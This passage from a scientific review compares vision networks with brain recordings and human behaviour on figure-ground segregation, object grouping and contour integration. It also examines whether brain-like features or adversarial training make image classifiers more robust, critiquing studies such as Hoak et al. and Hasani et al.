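Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare six CNNs and two vision transformers with the brain, layer by layer and moment by moment. Ten people had viewed 16,540 photographs of objects four times each and another 200 photographs 80 times each. For each model layer, the researchers compressed the activations to 3,000 numbers and fitted a linear regression to predict the EEG signal from them. They then correlated its predictions for the 200 test photographs with the signal recorded at 17 electrodes over the back of the head.

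For all eight networks, the best single layer reached a peak correlation between 0.63 and 0.66. These peaks came from fairly early model layers and from the first 60 to 150 ms of the brain's response. When the researchers combined all the layers of each network, AlexNet had the highest correlation, 0.677, although it is the oldest of the eight and much weaker at classification than newer networks. The differences between networks were small compared with the variation between participants.

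The transformers' results depended heavily on which part of the network the researchers used. A ViT usually has a token for each image patch and one extra token that summarises the whole image. With the summary token alone, the best layer of each transformer reached only 0.448. Including all the patch tokens as well raised this to 0.629 for CLIP and 0.660 for DINOv2. Averaging the patch tokens before including them gave little improvement, so the benefit came from preserving information about what was where in the image.

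Baghel and colleagues report that the last layers of the CNNs predicted the EEG signal poorly, while the late layers of the transformers continued to predict it fairly well after 200 ms. They suggest that CNNs lose information because their training forces them to sort images into a fixed set of categories, but their own controls count against this. MoCo-v1, which has the same architecture as an ordinary ResNet-50 but learned without labels, showed the same decline, as did CLIP-RN50, which learned to match images to text.

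A simpler explanation is that most of the CNN layers with weak results are at the very end of the network, where the activations no longer preserve position. The transformers also did worse when the researchers discarded position information. A fairer test would compare the last layer of each network that still has a spatial map. The late advantage is also hard to judge because Baghel and colleagues list only peak correlations, and their evidence for the later period is mainly curves and heat maps.

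They link the late signal to V4 and IT, but the recordings cannot show where it came from. Each electrode picks up activity from many areas, and all eight networks predicted the signal best at the same electrodes, at the back of the head. Timing does not identify the source either, because V1 remains active well after 200 ms, and by then its responses also reflect context, as the pasted elephant patches showed. Unlike EEG studies that change the background, the experiment did not vary figure and ground, so a network could predict these signals well without separating objects from their surroundings.

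### Two dots, one object or two

Behavioural tests measure more directly whether people and models divide a scene into the same objects. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), 72 students looked at photographs with two flickering dots and pressed a button to indicate whether both were on the same object. One dot was always at the centre, and the other about 3 or 6 degrees away. The distances were the same for same-object and different-object pairs, so the students could not infer the answer from distance.

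The students were right 90% of the time. They responded faster when both dots were on one object, especially when the dots were close together. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. The students responded more slowly when the dots lay on parts of an object with different textures, or when the scene contained several objects of the same kind. Reaction time therefore indicates how hard it is to group two parts of a scene.

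The researchers took the activations for the two patches under the dots from the last layer of nine networks. They trained a small classifier on about 30,000 other dot pairs to give the correct answer, and separately trained a similar readout to predict the students' average reaction times. The last column gives the correlation with reaction times, divided by the correlation between two halves of the students:

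| Network | Training | Correct answers (%) | Match to reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT | Self-distillation, large dataset | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 ViT | Self-distillation, large dataset | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Imitation of a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| MAE ViT | Reconstruction of masked patches | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO ViT | Self-distillation | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| ViT | Classification, larger ImageNet | 72.2 | 0.59 |
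| ViT | Classification, standard ImageNet | 70.6 | 0.59 |
| ConvNeXt | Classification, larger ImageNet | 67.4 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt | Classification, standard ImageNet | 60.0 | 0.47 |

Training mattered more than architecture. The ConvNeXt that learned from DINOv3 is a CNN, yet it did better than both transformers trained to classify photographs. The amount of data cannot explain the whole pattern, because the original DINO did better than the classifier trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

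The results may understate how well the classifiers group objects, since the researchers used only the last layer of each network. Tangemann and colleagues found figure-ground information mostly in middle layers when they probed networks, and training on classification can damage the last few layers. Testing every layer would show whether the classifiers lack object grouping or lose it near the output.

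The 0.83 score also overstates how well DINOv3 predicts reaction times. It is the correlation between DINOv3's predictions and the times from each half of the students (0.35), divided by the correlation between the two halves (0.42). Both halves contain random variation, but a perfect prediction of the true average times would contain none. By the usual formula for measurement noise, it would therefore correlate with each half at about √0.42 = 0.65. DINOv3's 0.35 is a little over half of that maximum. This correction doesn't change the order of the networks.

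Adeli and colleagues then looked for the property that made some networks more human-like. They compared the patch under the central dot with every other patch in the photograph and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patch from the same object is more similar to the central patch than a random patch from outside the object. For example, if three patches on a cup have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to the central patch, and three patches outside it have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the cup patch has the higher similarity in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

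Networks with a higher AUC also predicted reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine networks. However, this is a small sample from a few families, and the better networks differ from the others in several ways, so the researchers changed the similarities between patches directly. The similarities between all pairs of patches form a table called a Gram matrix. In the earlier example of a red ball on grass, it would contain 0.80 for the two ball patches and 0 for a ball patch and the grass. The researchers retrained the last block of four classifiers to make their Gram matrices more like DINOv3's, while still training them to classify.

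This raised the two transformers' match to reaction times from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70, and the CNNs also improved. ImageNet accuracy was the same as in networks retrained without the extra step. Making the transformers' summary tokens more like DINOv3's instead did not improve the match. This is good evidence that the pattern of similarities between patches contributes to human-like grouping in these networks. It does not show that the brain groups objects this way, and the researchers did not measure whether the retrained networks became more robust.

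### Recognizing objects from broken outlines

People can also recognize an object when only scattered pieces of its outline are visible. Joining these pieces into one outline is called contour integration. It can help figure-ground segregation when one object partly hides another, but it is a narrower ability because a complete outline does not by itself determine which side is the figure.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested contour integration in 50 people and 1,038 networks. The researchers used photographs of everyday objects without backgrounds and replaced the outlines with separate elements. One group of people saw round dots, and the other saw short line segments that followed the direction of the outline. The number of elements varied from 12% to 100% of the maximum. Each picture appeared for 200 ms, and people chose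 among 12 kinds of object, so chance accuracy was 8.3%.

Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of elements. The fitted curves for people and for the 528 networks that other groups had trained give these approximate averages:

| Viewer | 12% of elements | 35% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks, with a classifier trained on fragmented images | 25% | 35% | 44% |
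| Networks, without further training | 7% | 11% | 15% |

Individual networks differed widely from the average. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, performed almost as well as people without any training on the task. Across all 1,038 networks, accuracy correlated strongly with training dataset size (*r* = 0.814) and much less with computation per image (*r* = 0.334). Architecture mattered less than either. The best networks had been trained on billions of images.

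Both people and networks recognized objects more easily from line segments than from dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias. A network that is right for 60% of the segment pictures and 50% of the dot pictures has an integration bias of 10 percentage points. The bias was larger in networks trained on more data and in those that did better overall. The researchers conclude that networks learn contour integration from large datasets and do not need built-in lateral connections for it.

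The first part of this conclusion is plausible, but the integration bias does not isolate contour integration. Each line segment gives the direction of the outline at that point, and a network could use these directions without joining the segments. A control could keep the segments in place and rotate each one at random, which would break the outline but leave the segments intact.

Among 50 of the networks, those with a larger bias also tended to be more robust, with higher accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by changes such as noise and blur (*r* = 0.671). Training on more data could have raised both the bias and the accuracy. The researchers also trained small CNNs directly on fragmented images. These networks relied more on shape and less on texture than a network trained specifically to do so, but they became slightly worse at recognizing ordinary colour photographs.

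### How a feedforward network can join a contour

In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) tested networks on displays of 256 small striped patches in a loose grid. In half the displays, 12 of the patches lined up to form a path, and in the other half, the same 12 patches pointed in random directions. No single patch's orientation showed whether a path was present, so a network could succeed only by comparing patches.

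Probes on the layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet detected the path at most 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the task, accuracy reached 94.3%, even though AlexNet has no lateral or feedback connections. When they shifted the patches up to eight pixels off the path, accuracy fell almost to chance, although neighbouring patches were still close together and similar in orientation. The network had therefore learned to use alignment and not just similarity between neighbours.

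To find out what makes this possible, the researchers built versions of AlexNet with smaller windows. Units in the last convolutional layer of the original depend on a window 195 pixels wide. In the new versions, the windows were between 11 and 33 pixels wide. All versions had the same number of layers and could still classify photographs, with accuracies of 46% to 54%. After fine-tuning from the last convolutional layer, they detected the path as follows:

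| Width of window (pixels) | Accuracy on paths |
|---|---|
| 11 | 52.3% |
| 17 | 57.0% |
| 31 | 61.8% |
| 33 | 70.7% |
| 195 (original AlexNet) | 88.8% |

Better object recognition does not explain the original AlexNet's advantage, because a half-trained version that classified only 50% of photographs correctly still reached 89.3% on the paths. The narrow versions still did worse than the original when given later layers that covered the whole image. AlexNet appears to join nearby patches first and then combine these pieces over larger and larger areas.

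How closely AlexNet matched people depended on the curves used to train it. In an experiment with 78 people and 1,000 pairs of displays, people found straight paths easiest and sharper curves progressively harder. AlexNet fine-tuned on paths of many curvatures detected sharp curves better than people did, and its results correlated only weakly with theirs (*r* = 0.19). Fine-tuning on gentle curves of 20 degrees per step raised the correlation to 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.79 that the consistency of the human data allowed. Training on curves of 75 degrees gave a correlation of −0.63.

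The same architecture can agree with people almost perfectly or make nearly the opposite pattern of errors, depending on its training data. The researchers chose a training curvature of 20 degrees after comparing 16 curvatures with the human results, which somewhat inflates the best match. They claim that feedforward processing is sufficient for contour integration, which leaves open whether the brain does it that way. They do not suggest that people learn it through this kind of training.

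They also tested a pretrained ViT without fine-tuning, and probes found the path only 58% of the time. This is weak evidence about transformers, because the probes used only the summary token, which can omit much of what the patch tokens contain, as the EEG comparison showed.

A second task gave a less consistent result. People find it harder to judge whether two short lines are offset when a shape surrounds them, but adding more shapes of the same kind can make the judgement easier again. Psychologists call this uncrowding and usually explain it by grouping, since the added shapes form a pattern that the lines stand out from. VGG-19 did not show the effect when the researchers trained only a classifier on top of it. When they fine-tuned the whole network, usually one of the eight training runs failed, and about two of the other seven showed clear uncrowding. A feedforward network can therefore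 show uncrowding, but this one did so unreliably.

### Mice, monkeys and figures that only motion reveals

Comparisons between species add another kind of evidence, because some animals with a visual cortex separate figure from ground much less well than primates do. Luongo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation*, trained animals to indicate which side of a screen contained a square. The square and its background always moved in opposite directions, but the patterns differed:

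- Crossed stripes: the stripes on the square ran at right angles to those on the background.
- Shifted stripes: the stripes had the same orientation but did not line up at the square's edge.
- Random texture: the square and the background had the same kind of irregular texture, so the square was hard to find without motion.

Two macaques scored above 90% on crossed stripes, shifted stripes and random textures in the first session. Mice reached 88% on crossed stripes after seven days and 77% on shifted stripes after nine, but only about 71% on random textures after 13. Three of four mice learned the random textures in a more gradual programme of 26 sessions, but they fell to 60% on new textures. Stopping the motion removed nearly all evidence of a square, yet these mice still scored 87% on the textures they knew, so they had evidently memorized which texture went with which side. The monkeys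 did much worse on random textures without motion, as expected if they had been using the motion to find the square.

When the test was repeated in two more species, mouse lemurs, which are small primates, could find the square in new random textures, but treeshrews could not. The two species have similarly sharp eyesight, so poor vision does not explain the difference. Mice could learn to find a moving square when the background was still, which shows that they could see the motion.

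Recordings from 736 neurons in three visual areas of the mouse matched the behavioural results. No neuron signalled figure and ground, or which side owned an edge, consistently across the patterns. A linear decoder using 200 neurons explained 89% of the variation in the square's horizontal position for crossed stripes, 53% for shifted stripes and 9% for random textures.

Luongo and colleagues then gave the same displays to three models. A set of simple edge filters could locate the square among crossed stripes, but not in the other displays. Adding surround suppression did not change this. The middle and late layers of VGG-16 reproduced the order of difficulty found in mice, with crossed stripes easiest and random textures hardest.

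The edge-filter result affects how to interpret other experiments, because Lamme's classic figures also differed from the background in line orientation. An animal or network can locate such a figure from its edges alone, so success on crossed stripes is poor evidence of figure-ground segregation. This objection does not apply to recordings from the centre of the figure.

The researchers suggest that the mouse's strategy may be closer to that of a feedforward network than the primate's is. The comparison is limited because VGG-16 classifies still images and cannot detect motion, so it was bound to do badly on squares that only motion reveals, however well it can separate objects. A feedforward network that takes several video frames at once would be a fairer test. PredNet would also be a good candidate, since it developed border ownership only when it learned from moving scenes.

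The same displays were easy or hard for mice and for networks without feedback. This match does not show that mice process the images in a single forward pass, because Luongo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which figure-ground signals in mouse cortex depended on feedback. They did not record from primates with these displays, so the contrast between species rests mainly on behaviour. They also link the lack of explicit segmentation in deep networks to their vulnerability to adversarial examples, but none of their experiments tested that link.

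### When the same result has different causes

AlexNet's agreement with people on curved paths shows that a match in behaviour reveals little about mechanism. In monkeys, V1 neurons respond more strongly when their receptive field lies on a long contour, and the increase comes late, which suggests lateral connections or feedback. AlexNet has neither, yet after the right training, the displays that are hard for people are also hard for the model. Accuracy and reaction times can rule out a model that does not match them, but several mechanisms can produce a match. Correlations with EEG signals add information about timing, but they do not isolate the effect of context or identify the area that produces it.

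Experiments that change one possible cause and keep the rest the same are more informative. Narrowing AlexNet's windows and changing the similarities between a transformer's patches both revealed something about how those networks work. The pasted elephant patches did the same for V1 by changing the context around the same piece of image. Nobody seems to have run the pasted patches through a network and recorded from units whose receptive fields fit inside them. A feedforward network might reproduce the 5% increase at a real border, though not its delay. In a network with feedback, removing the feedback would show whether the increase depended on it.

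## Whether more brain-like models are more robust: correlations across models

If brain-like processing makes networks harder to fool, the existing networks that most resemble the brain should also be the most robust to attack. Researchers can test this without training new networks by scoring each existing one for brain similarity and robustness, then calculating the correlation between the two scores. The correlation depends a good deal on which measures they choose.

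### How Brain-Score measures resemblance

Brain-Score, a platform that tests vision models against measurements from primates, is a common source of similarity scores. As its *Benchmarks* page explains, each benchmark runs an experiment on a model, compares the results with primate data and divides the resulting score by a ceiling. The ceiling allows for noise in the data, which no model can predict. If the ceiling is 0.8 and a model's raw score is 0.4, its final score is 0.5.

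Neural benchmarks use recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. Many fit a regression from a model layer to the recorded responses, as Papale et al. did with VGG-19. Others compare a single property, such as the strength of surround suppression. Behavioural benchmarks compare a model's choices with people's. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, degraded or unusual images, so they do not measure resemblance to a brain.

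### AutoAttack and gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how quickly the network's error rises or falls as each colour value changes. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, staying within the perturbation budget.

Some defences hide the gradient that an attack follows without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a network begins by rounding every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten. A tiny change to a value of 144 has no effect because it still rounds to 140, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But 146 rounds to 150, so raising the value by two changes the rounded value by ten. This network could appear robust to a gradient attack and still fail when an attacker tries random changes.

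AutoAttack guards against this by combining four attacks. Two follow the gradient using different measures of error, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth changes square patches of the image by trial and error, without gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network withstands all four.

### A weak correlation across 144 models

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel ran AutoAttack on models from Brain-Score's collection. The first version, from 2025, covered 118 models and 106 benchmarks. The final version, published in January 2026, covers 144 models and 105 benchmarks. Most of the models are CNNs, but some are vision transformers or hybrids of the two.

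The researchers excluded seven networks with a built-in V1 stage because AutoAttack did not work on them. They suspect that gradient masking had made these networks look more robust than they were in earlier studies. That is plausible, but AutoAttack's failure cannot confirm it. The exclusion also removed some of the models most deliberately designed to resemble cortex.

In the first version, Hoak and colleagues found that a model's average neural score explained up to 13% of the variance in robust accuracy. The correlation is the square root of this share, or about 0.36. If both scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the more brain-like of two randomly chosen models is also the more robust is

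*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

With *r* = 0.36, the model with the higher neural score in a random pair would also be the more robust one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing a model's neural score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robust accuracy by only about 7%. The score is therefore of little use for choosing a robust model.

The relation was weaker in the larger set of models. The table gives the percentage of variance in robust accuracy that each average score explained, with results that were not statistically significant in parentheses:

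| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | (2.9) |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | (0.2) | (0.0) |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | (2.3) |

At the smallest budget, the engineering score explained about twice as much as the neural score. One likely reason is that robust accuracy depends partly on ordinary accuracy. A network that falls from 80% to 40% under attack has twice the robust accuracy of one that falls from 40% to 20%, although both lose half their correct answers. Judging by their names, several models in the first version were trained on only a small part of ImageNet. Such models would have low scores on most benchmarks and low robust accuracy, which alone would produce a positive correlation.

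All three relations weakened as the attacks grew stronger, even though the largest budget was only a quarter of the 4/255 standard for testing robust ImageNet classifiers. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets so that the models' accuracies would differ instead of all falling to zero. Their results therefore apply to weak attacks.

### The benchmarks that predicted robustness

Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. In the first version, robust models tended to score well on regression benchmarks for V1 and V2 responses to natural textures. In the final version, the neural benchmarks that correlated most strongly with robustness were those for V4 and IT at the smaller budgets and the V2 texture benchmark at the largest. Benchmarks based on human brain imaging mostly correlated negatively with robustness.

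Some of the other good predictors come from tests on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks that named the shape more often tended to be more robust, even at the largest budget. At the smallest budget, robustness also correlated with human-like behaviour on silhouettes that experimenters had broken up or rearranged. These distortions impair recognition more in people than in many networks.

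Hoak and colleagues conclude that recognizing objects without their normal spatial arrangement "actually hurts" robustness, but a correlation cannot establish that. The individual results should also be read with caution because 105 benchmarks at three budgets give 315 correlations, and about 16 of them would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The correlations are also not very large. The colour scale in the published heatmap runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and even a correlation of 0.4 would explain only 16% of the variation in the models' ranks.

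Of these results, the preference for shape is the most closely related to figure-ground segregation, since an object's shape is the outline of a figure. But a network can have this preference without responding differently to the same local content depending on whether it belongs to the figure or the ground.

One benchmark measures contextual modulation more directly, by comparing a model's surround suppression with that of monkey V1 neurons. It measures suppression as the drop in response when a striped patch grows beyond the size that produces the strongest response. The heatmap shows this benchmark's correlation with robustness only as a colour, and the text does not discuss it, so it is unclear whether models with more V1-like surround suppression are more robust. Surround suppression alone is probably not enough to make a model robust, since Pan and colleagues found it in AlexNet and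 VGG16, neither of which had adversarial training. None of the benchmarks appears to measure border ownership or figure-ground modulation.

### Adversarial training as a hidden cause

Adversarial training directly raises robustness. If it also raises a brain similarity score, the two will be correlated even if brain-like features do not protect against attacks. About a dozen of the 118 models in the first version have names that indicate some form of adversarial training. Hoak and colleagues did not analyse these models separately or repeat the analysis without them.

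A hypothetical example shows how much so few models can affect the correlation. Suppose 12 of 118 models are adversarially trained and each have a robust accuracy of 50%, while the other 106 each have 10%. Neural scores have the same standard deviation within both groups, but the 12 models score one standard deviation higher on average. Across all 118 models, the correlation between neural score and robust accuracy is then 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance, even though neural score does not predict robustness within either group.

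There is evidence that adversarial training raises some neural scores. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) describes two networks with V1-inspired components that became much better at predicting V1 responses after adversarial training, but less accurate at recognizing objects. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) also reports that adversarial training improves neural fit but worsens recognition. The V1 and V2 texture benchmarks in the first version of Hoak and colleagues' study measure the same kind of fit to neural responses, so adversarial training could account for much of their correlation with robustness.

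Hoak and colleagues plotted the models so that those with similar benchmark results lay close together. The most robust models formed a tight cluster, while the least robust were scattered. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a particular kind of brain similarity leads to robustness, but a shared training method could produce the same cluster.

Comparing only adversarially trained models reduces the problem. Reznik and colleagues did this with the 17 robust classifiers they had not used to make their images. Agreement with people's choices ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, but classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. Larger models tended to be more robust, but not more human-like. With 17 models, the test could have missed a moderate correlation. It also measured agreement with people's choices rather than similarity to neurons,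 so it does not rule out a link between robustness and similarity to V1 or V2 responses.

### Decisions decoded from monkeys and networks

Other studies instead test whether robust training makes networks more brain-like. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared networks with two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images of objects on natural scenes, in eight categories including boats, cars and faces. The researchers used 100 neurons from V4 and IT for each monkey.

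For every pair of categories, the researchers found the direction in the neural activity that best separated the two. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable. For boats and cars, it measures how boat-like or car-like the image appears to an observer, which can be a brain or a network. The researchers then correlated the decision variables of two observers within each category. The correlation is high if the same pictures of boats look car-like to both. Because the correlation is computed within a category, two observers can both be accurate and still have a low correlation.

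Noise lowers any such correlation, so Qian and colleagues corrected for it by splitting each set of neurons or units in half:

corrected correlation = *r*_between / √(*r*_A × *r*_B)

Here *r*_between is the average correlation between the two observers' halves, and *r*_A and *r*_B show how well each observer's own halves agree. If a monkey's halves correlate at 0.4 and a network's at 0.9, the denominator is √0.36 = 0.6. A measured correlation of 0.18 then becomes 0.3. The corrected averages were:

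| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 standard ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys. Lower accuracy does not explain the lack of improvement, because among the standard networks, the less accurate ones matched the monkeys better (*r* = −0.70). The loss of accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training should therefore have improved the match, if anything.

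The backgrounds may have contributed to the mismatch. Each image in this experiment showed an object against a scene, and Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds than ordinary ones do. Qian and colleagues did not vary objects and backgrounds separately, so their data cannot be used to test this. With only two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, the difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to show that adversarial training makes the match worse, but the result is evidence against a large improvement.

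### Fifteen properties of perception

Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested 32 networks for up to 15 properties known from perception experiments and recordings. For example, people find a picture more similar to its left-right mirror image than to its upside-down reflection, and they notice changes in an object's overall shape more readily than changes in its details. Two of the tests involve occlusion, where one object partly hides another, but none measures border ownership.

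Each test gives a value between −1 and 1, with negative values for an effect opposite to the brain's. The researchers added up the distances *D* between the network's values and those measured in people or monkeys:

score = 1 / (1 + Σ *D*)

If the brain's value is 0.3 and the network's is 0.1, the distance is 0.2. Any part of the distance below zero counts double, so a network value of −0.1 gives a distance of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

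Rajesh and colleagues tested two networks with and without adversarial training, and both scored lower with it. The standard ResNet-50 ranked 12th and its adversarially trained version 23rd. The standard ViT ranked 9th and its adversarially trained version last. The total distance from the brain grew from about 6.9 to 7.8 for the ResNet and from 6.6 to 9.9 for the ViT. Both distances also grew without the double weighting of negative values, so that penalty does not explain the result.

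The ResNet showed eight brain-like properties both before and after adversarial training, while the ViT went from six to five. Most of the change was therefore in the size of the effects. Differences between training runs could also have contributed to the change, because there was only one pair of networks for each architecture. Rajesh and colleagues warn against treating the combined score as a target, because a small effect in the brain may matter more for robust vision than a large one.

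### Predictions that small changes can upset

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) present a more favourable view of adversarial training in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. They used brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, and focused on three regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. For each of 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, they fitted a regression to predict each region's response from the network's activations.

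All the networks predicted the responses about equally well. This is a common difficulty, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) raises the same concern that similarity scores may fail to distinguish more brain-like models from less brain-like ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore altered the photographs to shift each prediction as far as possible:

sensitivity = max |*p*(*x* + δ) − *p*(*x*)|

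The standard networks' predicted responses to photographs shifted a lot after changes that people in a pilot test did not notice. In one case, a barely visible change pushed the predicted response of the face region far outside its expected range. The adversarially trained networks' predictions were much more stable.

The researchers then allowed larger changes to the photograph. With an adversarially trained network, raising the predicted response of the face region made parts of the photograph more face-like, and lowering it weakened those features. With standard networks, changes too small to see were enough to shift the prediction, so they gave no information about what the region responds to.

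McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that adversarially trained networks are better models of the brain. Their argument is partly circular, because adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small targeted changes, and low sensitivity is one of their main criteria for resembling the brain. This criterion relies on the reasonable expectation that the brain ignores changes people cannot see, but they did not test it by showing the altered photographs to anyone in a scanner.

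The changes made for one adversarially trained network also worked fairly well on the others. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks have learned features the brain uses. But these networks were all ResNet-50s, so some agreement is unsurprising. Qian and colleagues found even closer agreement among robust networks with different architectures, but those networks did not match monkeys any better.

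A stricter criterion would require a network to be as sensitive as the brain, rather than as insensitive as possible. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a way to measure how strongly small, targeted changes affect individual recording sites in monkey IT. The method gives a lower bound on each site's sensitivity, since a better attack might have a larger effect. If adversarially trained networks are already as robust as IT, as the title suggests, making them less sensitive could make them less like IT.

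### Why the measures disagree

These studies used different data and also measured different things. Suppose the brain separates boats from cars using a feature *a*, and a network contains *a* and an unrelated feature *b* that varies just as much. A regression can predict the brain's responses perfectly by using *a* and giving *b* zero weight. But if the direction that best separates boats from cars in the network is *a* + 3*b*, the network's categories depend mostly on *b*, and its decision variable correlates with the brain's at only 1/√(1 + 3²) = 0.32.

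A regression can also combine many units to predict a neuron's responses well even if no single unit behaves like that neuron. This may be why adversarial training improved the prediction of V1 responses in *Explaining V1 Properties* but made the networks' tuning less like that of V1 neurons. For figure-ground segregation, this means that a good fit to V1 or V2 does not show that any unit has a side preference or responds more strongly to a figure than to the background.

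The choice of comparison also matters. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) measures how well a model recovers brain responses relative to how well other brains do. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored higher than versions trained by ordinary classification, self-distillation or matching images to text. This side result comes from a single adversarially trained network, so it is weak evidence for a general benefit.

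Even the correlation between brain similarity and ordinary accuracy is positive in some studies and negative in others. *Brain-Score*, the paper that introduced the platform, found that more accurate networks scored higher, although the link weakened at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 across 594 vision models, whereas Qian and colleagues found −0.70 across 43. Robust accuracy depends partly on ordinary accuracy, so a similarity score can correlate with robustness, positively or negatively, simply because it correlates with accuracy. Comparing models with the same ordinary accuracy and kind of training would remove both influences. Brain-Score already has a surround suppression benchmark that could be used in this comparison, but researchers would need to add one for border ownership.

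## Building cortical context into networks and measuring robustness

To test whether a brain-like feature improves robustness, researchers can add it to one network and compare that network with an otherwise identical one. If only the modified network becomes more robust, the added feature must be the cause. Correlations across existing models cannot isolate the feature's effect, because models that have it also differ in training, size and accuracy.

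The addition may still help for reasons that have little to do with cortex. Mechanisms borrowed from the brain often blur the image slightly, add noise or favour coarse patterns over fine ones, and any of these alone can protect a network. For example, if an attacker raises every second pixel in a row by 1/255 and lowers the rest by the same amount, a layer that averages neighbouring pixels cancels the change but keeps the outline of a large object. To attribute a gain to contextual modulation, researchers need a control network with the same blur, noise or bias towards coarse patterns but no influence from the surround.

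### A fixed surround in the first model layer

Hasani, Soleymani Baghshah and Aghajan (2019), in *Surround Modulation*, added surround suppression to a small CNN. The first model layer of a CNN produces a set of maps, each recording where in the image one feature occurs. In half of these maps, the researchers replaced every value with a weighted sum of the values in the 5-by-5 square around it. The weight depends on the distance *d* from the centre:

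weight(*d*) = [*G*(*d*, 1.2) − *G*(*d*, 1.4)] / [*G*(0, 1.2) − *G*(0, 1.4)]

The function *G*(*d*, σ) = e^(−*d*²/2σ²) / (2πσ²) is a bell curve of width σ. Subtracting the broad curve from the narrow one gives positive weights near the centre and negative weights further out. In a 5-by-5 square, the centre has a weight of 1, its nearest neighbours 0.52 and the corners −0.13. If every value in the inner 3-by-3 square is 1 and the rest are 0, the weighted sum is 3.95. If every value in the 5-by-5 square is 1, the sum falls to 2.34. Extending the same feature beyond the inner square therefore lowers the response, roughly as in V1. The paper mentions that small squares may need slight adjustments to the weights, so the actual values may differ a little. The weights stay fixed during training.

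On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 43.8%. Adding an ordinary 5-by-5 layer with learnable weights instead raised it to only 41.3%, and using random fixed weights with the same mean and variance left it at 41.0%. The pattern of weights therefore matters, not just the extra layer.

The effect on robustness was larger. The researchers trained networks on photographs of objects under one kind of lighting and tested them under five others. Across six such experiments, the plain network's average accuracy fell from 84.5% under familiar lighting to 48.6% under unfamiliar lighting, while the average for the network with the surround fell from 90.6% to 73.9%. The best of three standard methods for improving generalization reached 55.2% under unfamiliar lighting. In a test on handwritten digits partly covered by random patches, the surround raised accuracy from 54.8% to 67.0%.

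These gains are in robustness to distribution shift, and Hasani and colleagues did not test an adversarial attack. Their lighting and occlusion results also lack the random-weight control. The weights act as a contrast filter that responds relatively weakly to uniform regions, and this alone could make a network less sensitive to lighting. A useful control would keep the positive centre and remove the negative ring around it.

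Even if the ring is responsible, it is too small to determine which region is the figure. The first-layer filters are three pixels wide, so with the added square each unit depends on a window seven pixels wide. Later layers might use the sharper contrast to separate objects, but Hasani and colleagues did not test them for figure-ground modulation or border ownership.

### A closer match to V1 without more robustness

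In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler added several mechanisms to the first stage of a ResNet-50. Center-surround antagonism uses the same difference of bell curves, but the network learns the widths. Local receptive fields give each position its own filter instead of a shared one. Cortical magnification resamples the image so that its center takes up more space, as the center of gaze does in V1.

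The fourth mechanism, tuned normalization, is a form of divisive normalization:

*x*′_c = *x*_c / (1 + Σ *pₖxₖ*)

Here *x*_c is the output of feature *c* at one position, and the sum runs over all the features at that position. The weight *pₖ* is largest for the feature halfway round the list from *c*, so with eight features, feature 5 suppresses feature 1 the most. If feature 1 has an output of 6 and the weighted sum is 2, its new output is 6 / (1 + 2) = 2.

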